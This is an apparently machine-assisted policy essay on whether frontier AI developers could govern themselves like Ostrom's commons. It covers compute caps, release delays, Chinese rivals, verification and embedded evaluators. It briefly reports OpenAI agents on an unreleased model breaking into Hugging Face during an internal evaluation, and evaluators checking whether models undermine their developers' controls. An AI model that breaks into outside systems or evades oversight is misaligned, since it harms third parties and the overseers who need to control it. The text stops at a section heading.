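Time to prepare fits better, because advances spread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies likewise followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own. A developer that pushes the frontier forward shortens the time everyone has to prepare, while one that waits gives some of that time to its rivals. Unlike a fish stock, though, lost time cannot be replenished. A company far behind the leaders can also speed up a great deal before it affects how much time others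 have.

### Pooling resources and restraining rivals

A chip running one company's training job cannot run another's at the same time, but its owner can easily exclude other users, so it is private property unless several users agree to pool it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) studies such pooling in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. He counts a resource as a commons if it can run short in some way that matters for governing it, even when copying it leaves no less for others. A published dataset qualifies because it needs continuing work to check it, host it and record who consented to its use, and the labour for that work is scarce.

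He applies Ostrom's eight principles to training data, model weights, compute, benchmarks and energy. In a data cooperative, members contribute their data, vote on the rules and share the proceeds. For weights, his main example is BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer and released. He argues that publishing weights does not create a commons if one company still controls the data and chips behind them. For compute, he discusses a proposed US national research resource and a European network of public supercomputers. Both give researchers access to publicly funded machines, but officials decide who can use them, so they fall short of self-government.

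Graduated sanctions are among the weakest features of these arrangements, because members can do little about free riders except expel them. Garrido-Merchán's ratings are his own judgement, and he says they are not measurements.

A consortium that pools its chips aims to produce more, and it succeeds when it trains a better model. Rivals that agree to a limit succeed when none of them trains a model that is too dangerous. A free rider in the consortium uses the pool without contributing to it, while a free rider under a limit keeps training past the limit as the others wait. If frontier developers trained only on a jointly owned cluster, they would share a real common-pool resource and could restrain each other by rationing time on it, but they would first have to give up their own chips.

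### The industry against the design principles

Few companies can afford the chips needed to develop frontier AI, and their leaders know each other. In this respect the industry is closer to Törbel than to Hardin's pasture, which was open to all. However, nobody has defined which companies count as frontier developers. A company seven months behind may not count today, but it could by the time the others have negotiated a limit.

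A limit on compute needs to fit how developers use it, which can change quickly. In early 2024, pre-training used about 67 percent of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, and post-training, which refines a model afterwards, used about 5 percent. By late 2026 the projected shares were 7 and 55 percent, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A cap written in early 2024 that counted only pre-training would have covered about two-thirds of the two companies' compute at first, but only a projected 7 percent by late 2026.

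A fair formula for limiting developers would also be hard to find. The pumpers in Raymond Basin agreed to cut their use by the same proportion, and each cared mainly about having enough water for itself. A developer also cares whether it is ahead of the others. A proportional cut would preserve the leader's advantage, giving the other developers a reason to refuse it, while an equal cap would require the largest cut from the leader.

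A handful of developers can all take part in writing the rules that bind them, whereas the 500 pumpers of West Basin needed an association to do so. Some evidence suggests that the developers can organise. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against the copying of their models. But that mechanism protects its members from outsiders and each of them profits from it, while a limit on training would cost them money.

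**Conflict resolution.** Frontier developers have no equivalent of Valencia's water court, and their small number is a disadvantage here. If one of four developers accused another of exceeding a cap, and both stepped aside as the court's syndics did, only two would be left to judge, and both would gain if the accused had to stop. The developers would probably need an outside arbitrator, who would have to see trade secrets to decide a case.

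**Nested layers.** Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that professional bodies can govern much of how people use AI, because the relevant knowledge comes from practice. For example, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that rely on tools its members consider unsafe. But the essay concedes that adding such layers cannot stop a few companies from controlling the most powerful models. It leaves the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to governments, acting alone or together. The layer above national governments is the weakest, since no body has power over both the United States and China. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that local and international problems have a similar logic, so lessons from villages should help countries cooperate. The logic may be similar, but the West Basin agreement also needed a court to bind Hawthorne.

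### Harm to people outside the group

Even if inspectors could check every limit and competition law let developers agree on one, the developers might choose the wrong limit. According to Cosmos Institute, the most important feature of successful commons is that the users bear the consequences of how they govern. But if an AI model helps someone release a dangerous virus, most of the victims will have had no part in building the model.

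Suppose a precaution would cost the developers $10 million and prevent $100 million in expected harm, of which only $5 million would fall on them. They would reject it without breaking any promise. Even with honest members, good inspectors and a fair court, the group could fully comply with a limit that was far too loose.

The best reply is that one company's accident would hurt all the others. Governments might shut down every large training run while they investigated, and customers might abandon unrelated products. If this raised the developers' share of the harm from 5 to 15, the precaution would be worth its cost to them. A government could strengthen this incentive by announcing in advance that it would act against the whole industry after an accident. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, where public losses could be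 many times the combined value of all developers.

### Breaches that cannot be undone

Alanya's fishers spent more than a decade improving their lottery. They might lose part of a season to a bad rule, but they could then try another. Graduated sanctions, which start with a small penalty, likewise make sense only if the group will survive the first offence. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot recall the copies, so doubling the fine for a second offence would not undo the first release.

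However, mistakes were harder to reverse in some of Ostrom's cases. Seawater threatened to ruin the groundwater basins near Los Angeles, but the pumpers organised in time. They had some warning because wells near the coast were failing first. AI developers may also get warnings from smaller accidents, although these would not necessarily resemble a large one.

Most breaches of an AI agreement would be reversible. A developer might file a report late or exceed a compute cap by a few percent, and mild penalties would suit both. The group could require permission before the few acts that nobody can reverse, such as publishing weights, instead of relying on punishment afterwards.

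### Leads and the speed of change

A developer that broke a limit might gain a decisive lead, which no farmer could do by stealing water. That lead could then keep growing if the developer's AI sped up its research. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that AI may be close to speeding up AI research.

Leads have so far been short, and the spread of ideas tends to shorten them. But ideas spread mostly from released models, so a developer that broke the rules could protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself. Restricting chip sales looks more promising. Even a leading developer needs new chips to stay ahead, and only a few suppliers make the best ones. If they refused to sell to a developer that had broken the rules, it would struggle to keep its lead. This would not help much if the developer already had enough chips to finish the race, and suppliers would have to give up sales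 to one of their largest customers.

The speed of AI progress also makes it hard to settle on good rules. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Thomas Dietz and colleagues write that locally evolved institutions have sustained resources for centuries but "often fail when rapid change occurs". AcaWiki's summary of the article lists moderate rates of change among the conditions for effective governance, along with frequent face-to-face contact and the ability to exclude outsiders easily. The final agreement in West Basin took 16 years to reach, and several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

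A few developers could renegotiate much faster than 500 pumpers. They could also set a compute cap by a formula that lowers it as algorithms improve. Central Basin finished in a quarter of the time by copying its neighbour, and AI developers might save time by borrowing rules from other industries. But each renegotiation would give a developer that regretted signing another chance to block the agreement or leave it.

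### Chinese developers

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects that have not slowed would otherwise pull ahead. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that Stanford's AI Index suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage.

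An agreement depends on whether Chinese developers would keep their present speed if the Americans slowed down. A December 2026 analysis of this question in the newsletter ChinaTalk puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American progress.

One way followers learn is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to a ChinaTalk analysis that builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation then recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. The total benefit of following is probably larger, according to the analysis, because followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply,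 hear about promising techniques and steal secrets.

The analysis considers two kinds of American slowdown. In one, developers accept limits on their compute or on using AI for research. ChinaTalk expects they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability requires several times more compute than the last. The figures above allow a rough estimate of the loss. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, it is worth about 3.25 months. Halving their compute would then reduce American developers' lead from 6.5 months to about 3, and cutting it by three-quarters would eliminate the lead. This estimate is probably too high, since a slower frontier would give Chinese developers less to copy. But under a fixed cap, the lead would keep shrinking if China's compute continued to grow.

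In the other scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer. If learning from American models moves Chinese developers ahead by about six months, and the Americans delay each release by six months, Chinese developers have to learn from models that are six months older. The true gap could stay the same or widen. Outsiders are therefore less able to undermine a waiting period before release than a compute cap, but a waiting period does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

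These estimates rest on little direct evidence. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the lead to account for this. It also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what form a slowdown would take.

American developers are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says that its new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy. If the safeguards do work, the American lead might grow towards 13 months, but Chinese developers would no longer learn from American models, so they would not slow down when the Americans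 did. A complete American pause of 12 months would then use up almost the whole lead.

Chips give the US government another way to restrain outsiders. Chinese developers rent many of their best chips in foreign data centres, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, said that losing all foreign compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

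It is uncertain whether the government will enforce the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had already reached China despite earlier controls. China is also trying to make its own chips, and one consultant told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether they can sustain long training runs. In the meantime, developers cannot exclude their Chinese rivals by themselves and depend on a government that can change its policy. Törbel's villagers would have been in a similar position if only a distant official could have kept strangers off their pasture.

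Treating Chinese developers as intruders may also make them harder to recruit as members. After Amodei called for pacing, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed his proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit". In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risks seriously but will not accept that China's progress is the problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers held up releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. Beijing could therefore probably enforce a limit on its own developers if it wanted one.

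It is also unclear how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Qian asked people in Washington, and none of them had a clear answer. She argues that they overrate some of China's advantages, such as its abundant electricity, which cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. If no lead feels large enough, stricter chip controls will not make American developers more willing to hold back.

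### Open weights and new entrants

An agreement can bind a company that publishes a model's weights but not the thousands of people who download them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for leading Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported. If closed developers held back a dangerous capability but open developers kept their pace, the public might still have it within half a year.

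That is probably too pessimistic for a limit on release, because open developers also learn from closed models, and the limit would leave them less to learn from. The problem is more serious for safeguards. A company can refuse to let its own chatbot help with cyberattacks, but anyone who has the weights of a similar model can try to remove its refusals.

Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and Schaefer describes openness as a geopolitical position for China. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, now build on Chinese ones. She thinks a major security incident could turn the Chinese government against open releases. If so, outsiders might accept a limit on open releases, the limit they most need to accept, only after the kind of incident it was meant to prevent.

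New companies are a different problem, because an agreement could attract them, as good catches attracted more boats to Bodrum. If the leading AI developers agreed to stop advancing, their models would be a fixed target for a newcomer, which could hire people who already knew how to build them. The cost of chips would slow it down, but investors might pay if every established rival had promised not to compete. Unlike the rights-holders in the Los Angeles basins, frontier developers could not sue a newcomer for ignoring a contract it had never signed. They could ask chip suppliers and cloud companies not to serve it, but these would have little reason to turn away a paying customer unless the law required it.

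## Checking promises about compute and promises about release

A developer that releases a model has to tell the public about it, so its rivals find out the same day and can buy access to test it. If a developer had promised not to publish a model's weights, one working download link would prove it had broken that promise.

A training run is much harder for rivals to detect. The data centre may be doing other work at the same time, and the developer need not say when the run starts or ends. Employees can then use the model for months before any customer hears of it. Better algorithms are even harder to detect from outside, because they may let a company train a stronger model with the same chips and electricity. These delays matter because, in the repeated game, rivals could trust each other only if they discovered breaches soon enough.

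### Counting operations

Several organisations besides the developer hold records that would help an inspector check a compute cap.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and distributors | The most compute a buyer could have | Resold and smuggled chips |
| Electricity use | The utility and the data centre's operator | Roughly how many chips are running | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
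| Cloud bills | Cloud providers | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | The purpose of the work, and chips rented elsewhere |
| Training logs | The developer | The operations used in each run | Any run the developer does not report |

An inspector could use chip sales and cloud bills to work out the largest run a developer could attempt. Electricity use would show how much of that capacity was active, and the logs would show how the developer says it was used. Rivals could do a little of this themselves, for example by estimating a data centre's size from satellite images.

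Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can complete at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40 percent of their maximum, which engineers call 40 percent utilisation, the run uses

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which this run would pass after about 58 days. The whole run would use only 16 percent of a cap of 10²⁷.

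If the inspector knew the number of chips and days but not the utilisation, they would need the developer's logs to tell whether the run exceeded California's threshold. The total would be 0.97 × 10²⁶ at 25 percent utilisation, just below the threshold, and 1.9 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent. A rough count would be enough for a run far above or below the threshold.

An inspector can partly check the logs against the site's electricity use. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the run needs about 70 megawatts. A site drawing 140 megawatts would be using enough power for a second run of the same size, and the inspector should ask what the other chips were being used for.

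The developers would also have to agree on what to count. Chips complete more operations per second when they use less precise arithmetic, so two companies could report different totals for similar work. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Counting these later stages matters more now that they use so much of developers' compute.

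A fixed compute cap becomes less strict as algorithms improve, even if compute is measured perfectly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁷ operations would allow a model after one year that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ when the developers signed, and after two years one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁷. To remain equally strict, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the end of the second year. If efficiency only doubled each year, the cap would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁶.

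A formula could lower the cap automatically, but it would have to use an average rate of algorithmic improvement. A developer with better private algorithms than its rivals would still get more from each operation, and counting chips or metering electricity would not reveal this. An inspector would have to test the finished model or read the training code, which developers are especially reluctant to share.

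### Tests and waiting periods

Outsiders can only partly check release promises, too. Under a 60-day waiting period, a developer that puts a model on sale on 1 June must have finished training it by 2 April. The release date is public, but only the developer's records show when training finished. Developers also keep adjusting models after the main training run, so the agreement would have to define when training ends.

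Rivals usually cannot tell how thoroughly a developer tested a model before release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final model, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR also warned that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on judgement calls. Such judgement calls could decide whether a model was released under a capability threshold, which holds back any model above a certain level of ability.

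A system may pass a test only because the testers have not found the problem yet. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. They later combined the flaws with another technique and took control in about half of their attempts. CAISI did this work under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI.

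OpenAI has since supported compulsory federal tests for the most capable models. However, CSO Online (2026) reported that it does not want regulators to decide whether a company may deploy a model. A government could then establish that a developer had crossed a capability threshold but be unable to stop the release.

Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm while a model is still internal. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents running on an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal evaluation. A rule that required tests only before public release would not yet have applied to that model.

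Outsiders can examine internal models if developers allow it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. One organisation was able to assess four competitors in the same month, which is encouraging for a joint agreement. But a yearly assessment, for example, would not show whether researchers kept to a limit on internal use during the rest of the year.

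### What embedded evaluators have been promised

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic so that they could check it continuously. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

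A team from METR had started work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

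Anthropic is giving its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Work by the consulting firm Accenture is also at an early stage, although Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's.

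OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce was due to begin a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests in early December.

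According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a reposted NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

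Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can often approve the assessors' staff and choose whom they interview. Transluce's published terms confirm that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The terms also let Transluce ask for more access and tell the public what OpenAI refused. Being able to disclose refusals is a real protection, because an unexplained refusal would look bad, but it does not give Transluce the evidence OpenAI withheld.

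The subject of these assessments is a bigger problem for verifying an agreement than their length. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes all four but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the main job Amodei had described, and it is the one that rivals who had agreed to a limit would need done.

### Who pays

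Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly but says that in the long term the money should come from governments or a shared pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR uses its own money, and reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers compute costs and provides devices and workspace.

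According to Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for evaluation. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, but the announcement does not describe the $1 billion as a fee. Some press accounts oversimplify these financial ties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, for example, says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years.

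The same article says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article does not give the amount or date. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which could be true even if Open Philanthropy had funded it. Readers may reasonably care about the personal ties to Anthropic, but they are different from a payment by the company under review.

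In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Accenture could find the condition on other business hard to meet because it helps companies adopt AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers. A firm with several such clients would depend less on any one of them, but might not want a reputation for harsh reports.

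### What evaluators may tell others

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrowly defined categories, but METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what it removed. Shortly before these terms became public, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

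Apollo must also let OpenAI request redactions, but OpenAI cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so rivals would learn nothing from the public report about the models they find hardest to observe. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's published terms do not provide for any report to rivals or governments.

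An embedded evaluator at an AI company can publish a critical report, but somebody else has to decide what happens next, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can act on what they find. If the company has signed an agreement with its rivals, the rivals also need to know that the report covers the limit they care about.

Evaluators cannot freely share their evidence with a developer's rivals. Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share this information when the need is strong enough. The embedded METR team must keep its work from METR colleagues, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

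An organisation holding several developers' secrets would also attract thieves. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk would grow if the same organisation kept the training records of every frontier developer.

An evaluator can limit what rivals learn by publishing only a verdict. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations and a developer had used 4 × 10²⁶, the evaluator would certify that the run was below the cap and keep the exact figure private. Rivals would then have to trust that the evaluator had seen every run, so the terms of the evaluator's access would have to be public.

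The reliability of an outside review depends heavily on who selects the evidence. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A developer trying to hide something could withhold a document or steer the evaluator towards employees likely to support its account. METR has since proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make such concealment harder.

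Employees must also feel safe talking to the new assessors. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz warns that this could discourage others from speaking to the assessors. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, staff may have trouble telling which conversations are allowed.

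Even when employees cooperate, inspectors have too much material to review themselves. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. A permanent team would have more time, but it would have to follow many training runs instead of a single incident.

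### Who could carry out each check

In the table, a third party means an evaluator that a developer has hired or invited.

| What someone has to check | Rivals | A third party | A state inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer has released a model or its weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It waited long enough after training | Only the release date | Yes, with training records | Yes, with training records |
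| It tested the model properly | Only if the developer shares the evidence | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, with access to the model |
| A declared run stayed under the compute cap | Rough estimates only | Yes, with logs | Yes, with logs and suppliers' records |
| It did not use a model internally for banned research | No | Probably, with continuing access | Probably, with continuing access |
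| It has no undeclared runs or data centres | Only by chance or from leaks | Only if it can follow every lead | Best placed, but could still miss some |

Anyone can notice a release without legal powers. All the other checks can also begin voluntarily, as METR's work at Anthropic shows, but they last only as long as the developer cooperates. A company that had broken a limit would have a strong reason to narrow the evaluator's access or end the arrangement. Its rivals could treat this as a breach if their agreement required continuing access and they found out promptly.

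A government inspector won't necessarily know more than a private one. CAISI needed OpenAI's cooperation for its tests, and METR may currently know more about what happens inside Anthropic than any official does. But with roughly five frontier developers to cover, a government could probably build the team it needs. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests that at this scale, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry of assessors.

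Either kind of inspector could check a developer's conduct against written rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, documents how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, as California's law requires. But an inspector can't tell from the document alone whether the company follows it. The inspector needs to compare it with what employees do, and may need legal authority to demand records and protect people who speak up.

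The search for undeclared computing is the check that most clearly needs such authority. An evaluator inside one company can ask about its contracts, but cannot force a chip maker, utility or cloud provider to disclose its records. A government can require all of them to keep records, and can then compare those records with the developer's account. An American inspector would still need China's cooperation to check a Chinese data centre.

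## What AI developers have promised, and what they have kept

Frontier developers have made joint safety promises since July 2023. None of those promises capped anyone's compute or set a fine for breaking it. They are still useful evidence about self-governance because some are much harder to keep than others. Describing what a new model can do is good advertising, whereas stopping a training run could make a developer fall behind its competitors.

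### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what developers agreed to do. Before a major release, a company would have its own staff and outsiders attack the model to find dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or copying itself, a practice called red-teaming. The company would then publish a report on the model's abilities, limitations and test results. It would protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal employees, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments.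 The remaining commitments covered labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on harms to society, and AI projects on problems such as cancer.

According to the document's introduction, companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before release. But the eight commitments only require them to test and report. A company could find a serious danger, describe it publicly and sell the model the same day without breaking any commitment.

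In the July version, the duties that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company a few months behind the leaders could therefore have kept releasing models without having to test them. The September version instead covered new models more powerful than the company's own best one, which closed this gap for the companies that signed it.

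The companies accepted no penalty for breaking the commitments, which they intended to last only until regulations covered the same issues. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that nobody had said who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. They took 30 specific duties from the wording of the commitments and gave a company one point for each duty that its own publications showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately made all 480 judgements and agreed on about 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

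OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. Scores varied even more between duties:

| Duty | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
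| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The duties at the top of the table are easy to meet or help to sell the product. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. All 16 companies met the duty to join a forum by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two to share non-public information with a government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models.

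Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of them scoring zero. The average score is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section, but only the lower figure fits the paper's individual scores. Weak protection could undermine a limit on release, since a thief could publish the weights.

A company may have scored low because it disclosed little rather than because it broke its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and describing security measures in detail could make theft easier. High scores can also mislead, because companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labelling them, and the scorers gave credit for helpful steps even if a company did something contradictory elsewhere. The scores also can't show how many of these things the companies would have done without promising anything.

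The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports that help companies carry out their voluntary commitments, which may have raised its members' scores. But its members are also large companies that build frontier models, while some of the other signatories largely do not develop models.

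The Forum could grow into a self-governing body, but so far it has mainly given advice. The 2023 commitments had nothing like Törbel's fines or Valencia's water court behind them, so their mixed results are better evidence about unenforced promises than about the kind of self-governance Ostrom studied. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and calls the developers' voluntary commitments the weakest design, although they are what governs the most capable systems. He also notes that the commitments are voluntary because the developers designed them that way.

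### Frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise about training and releasing AI models. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set out what level of severe risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If the company could not reduce the risk enough, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

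This promise to stop applies only past a threshold that each company set for itself, with advice from governments "as appropriate". A company could set its threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. Companies could also change their approach if they published their reasons. As with the White House commitments, they accepted no penalty for breaking their promises.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that, months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, the first part of their commitment. The eight included all three Chinese companies the paper names: Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

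Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria draw on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Schaffelder and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

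They also found the frameworks too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. This hurts self-governance more than a low score does, because trust between rivals in the repeated game depends on their noticing a breach.

Developers were also slow to keep an earlier promise about testing. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. OpenAI has since worked with both the UK institute and its American counterpart.

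### Anthropic's promise to pause

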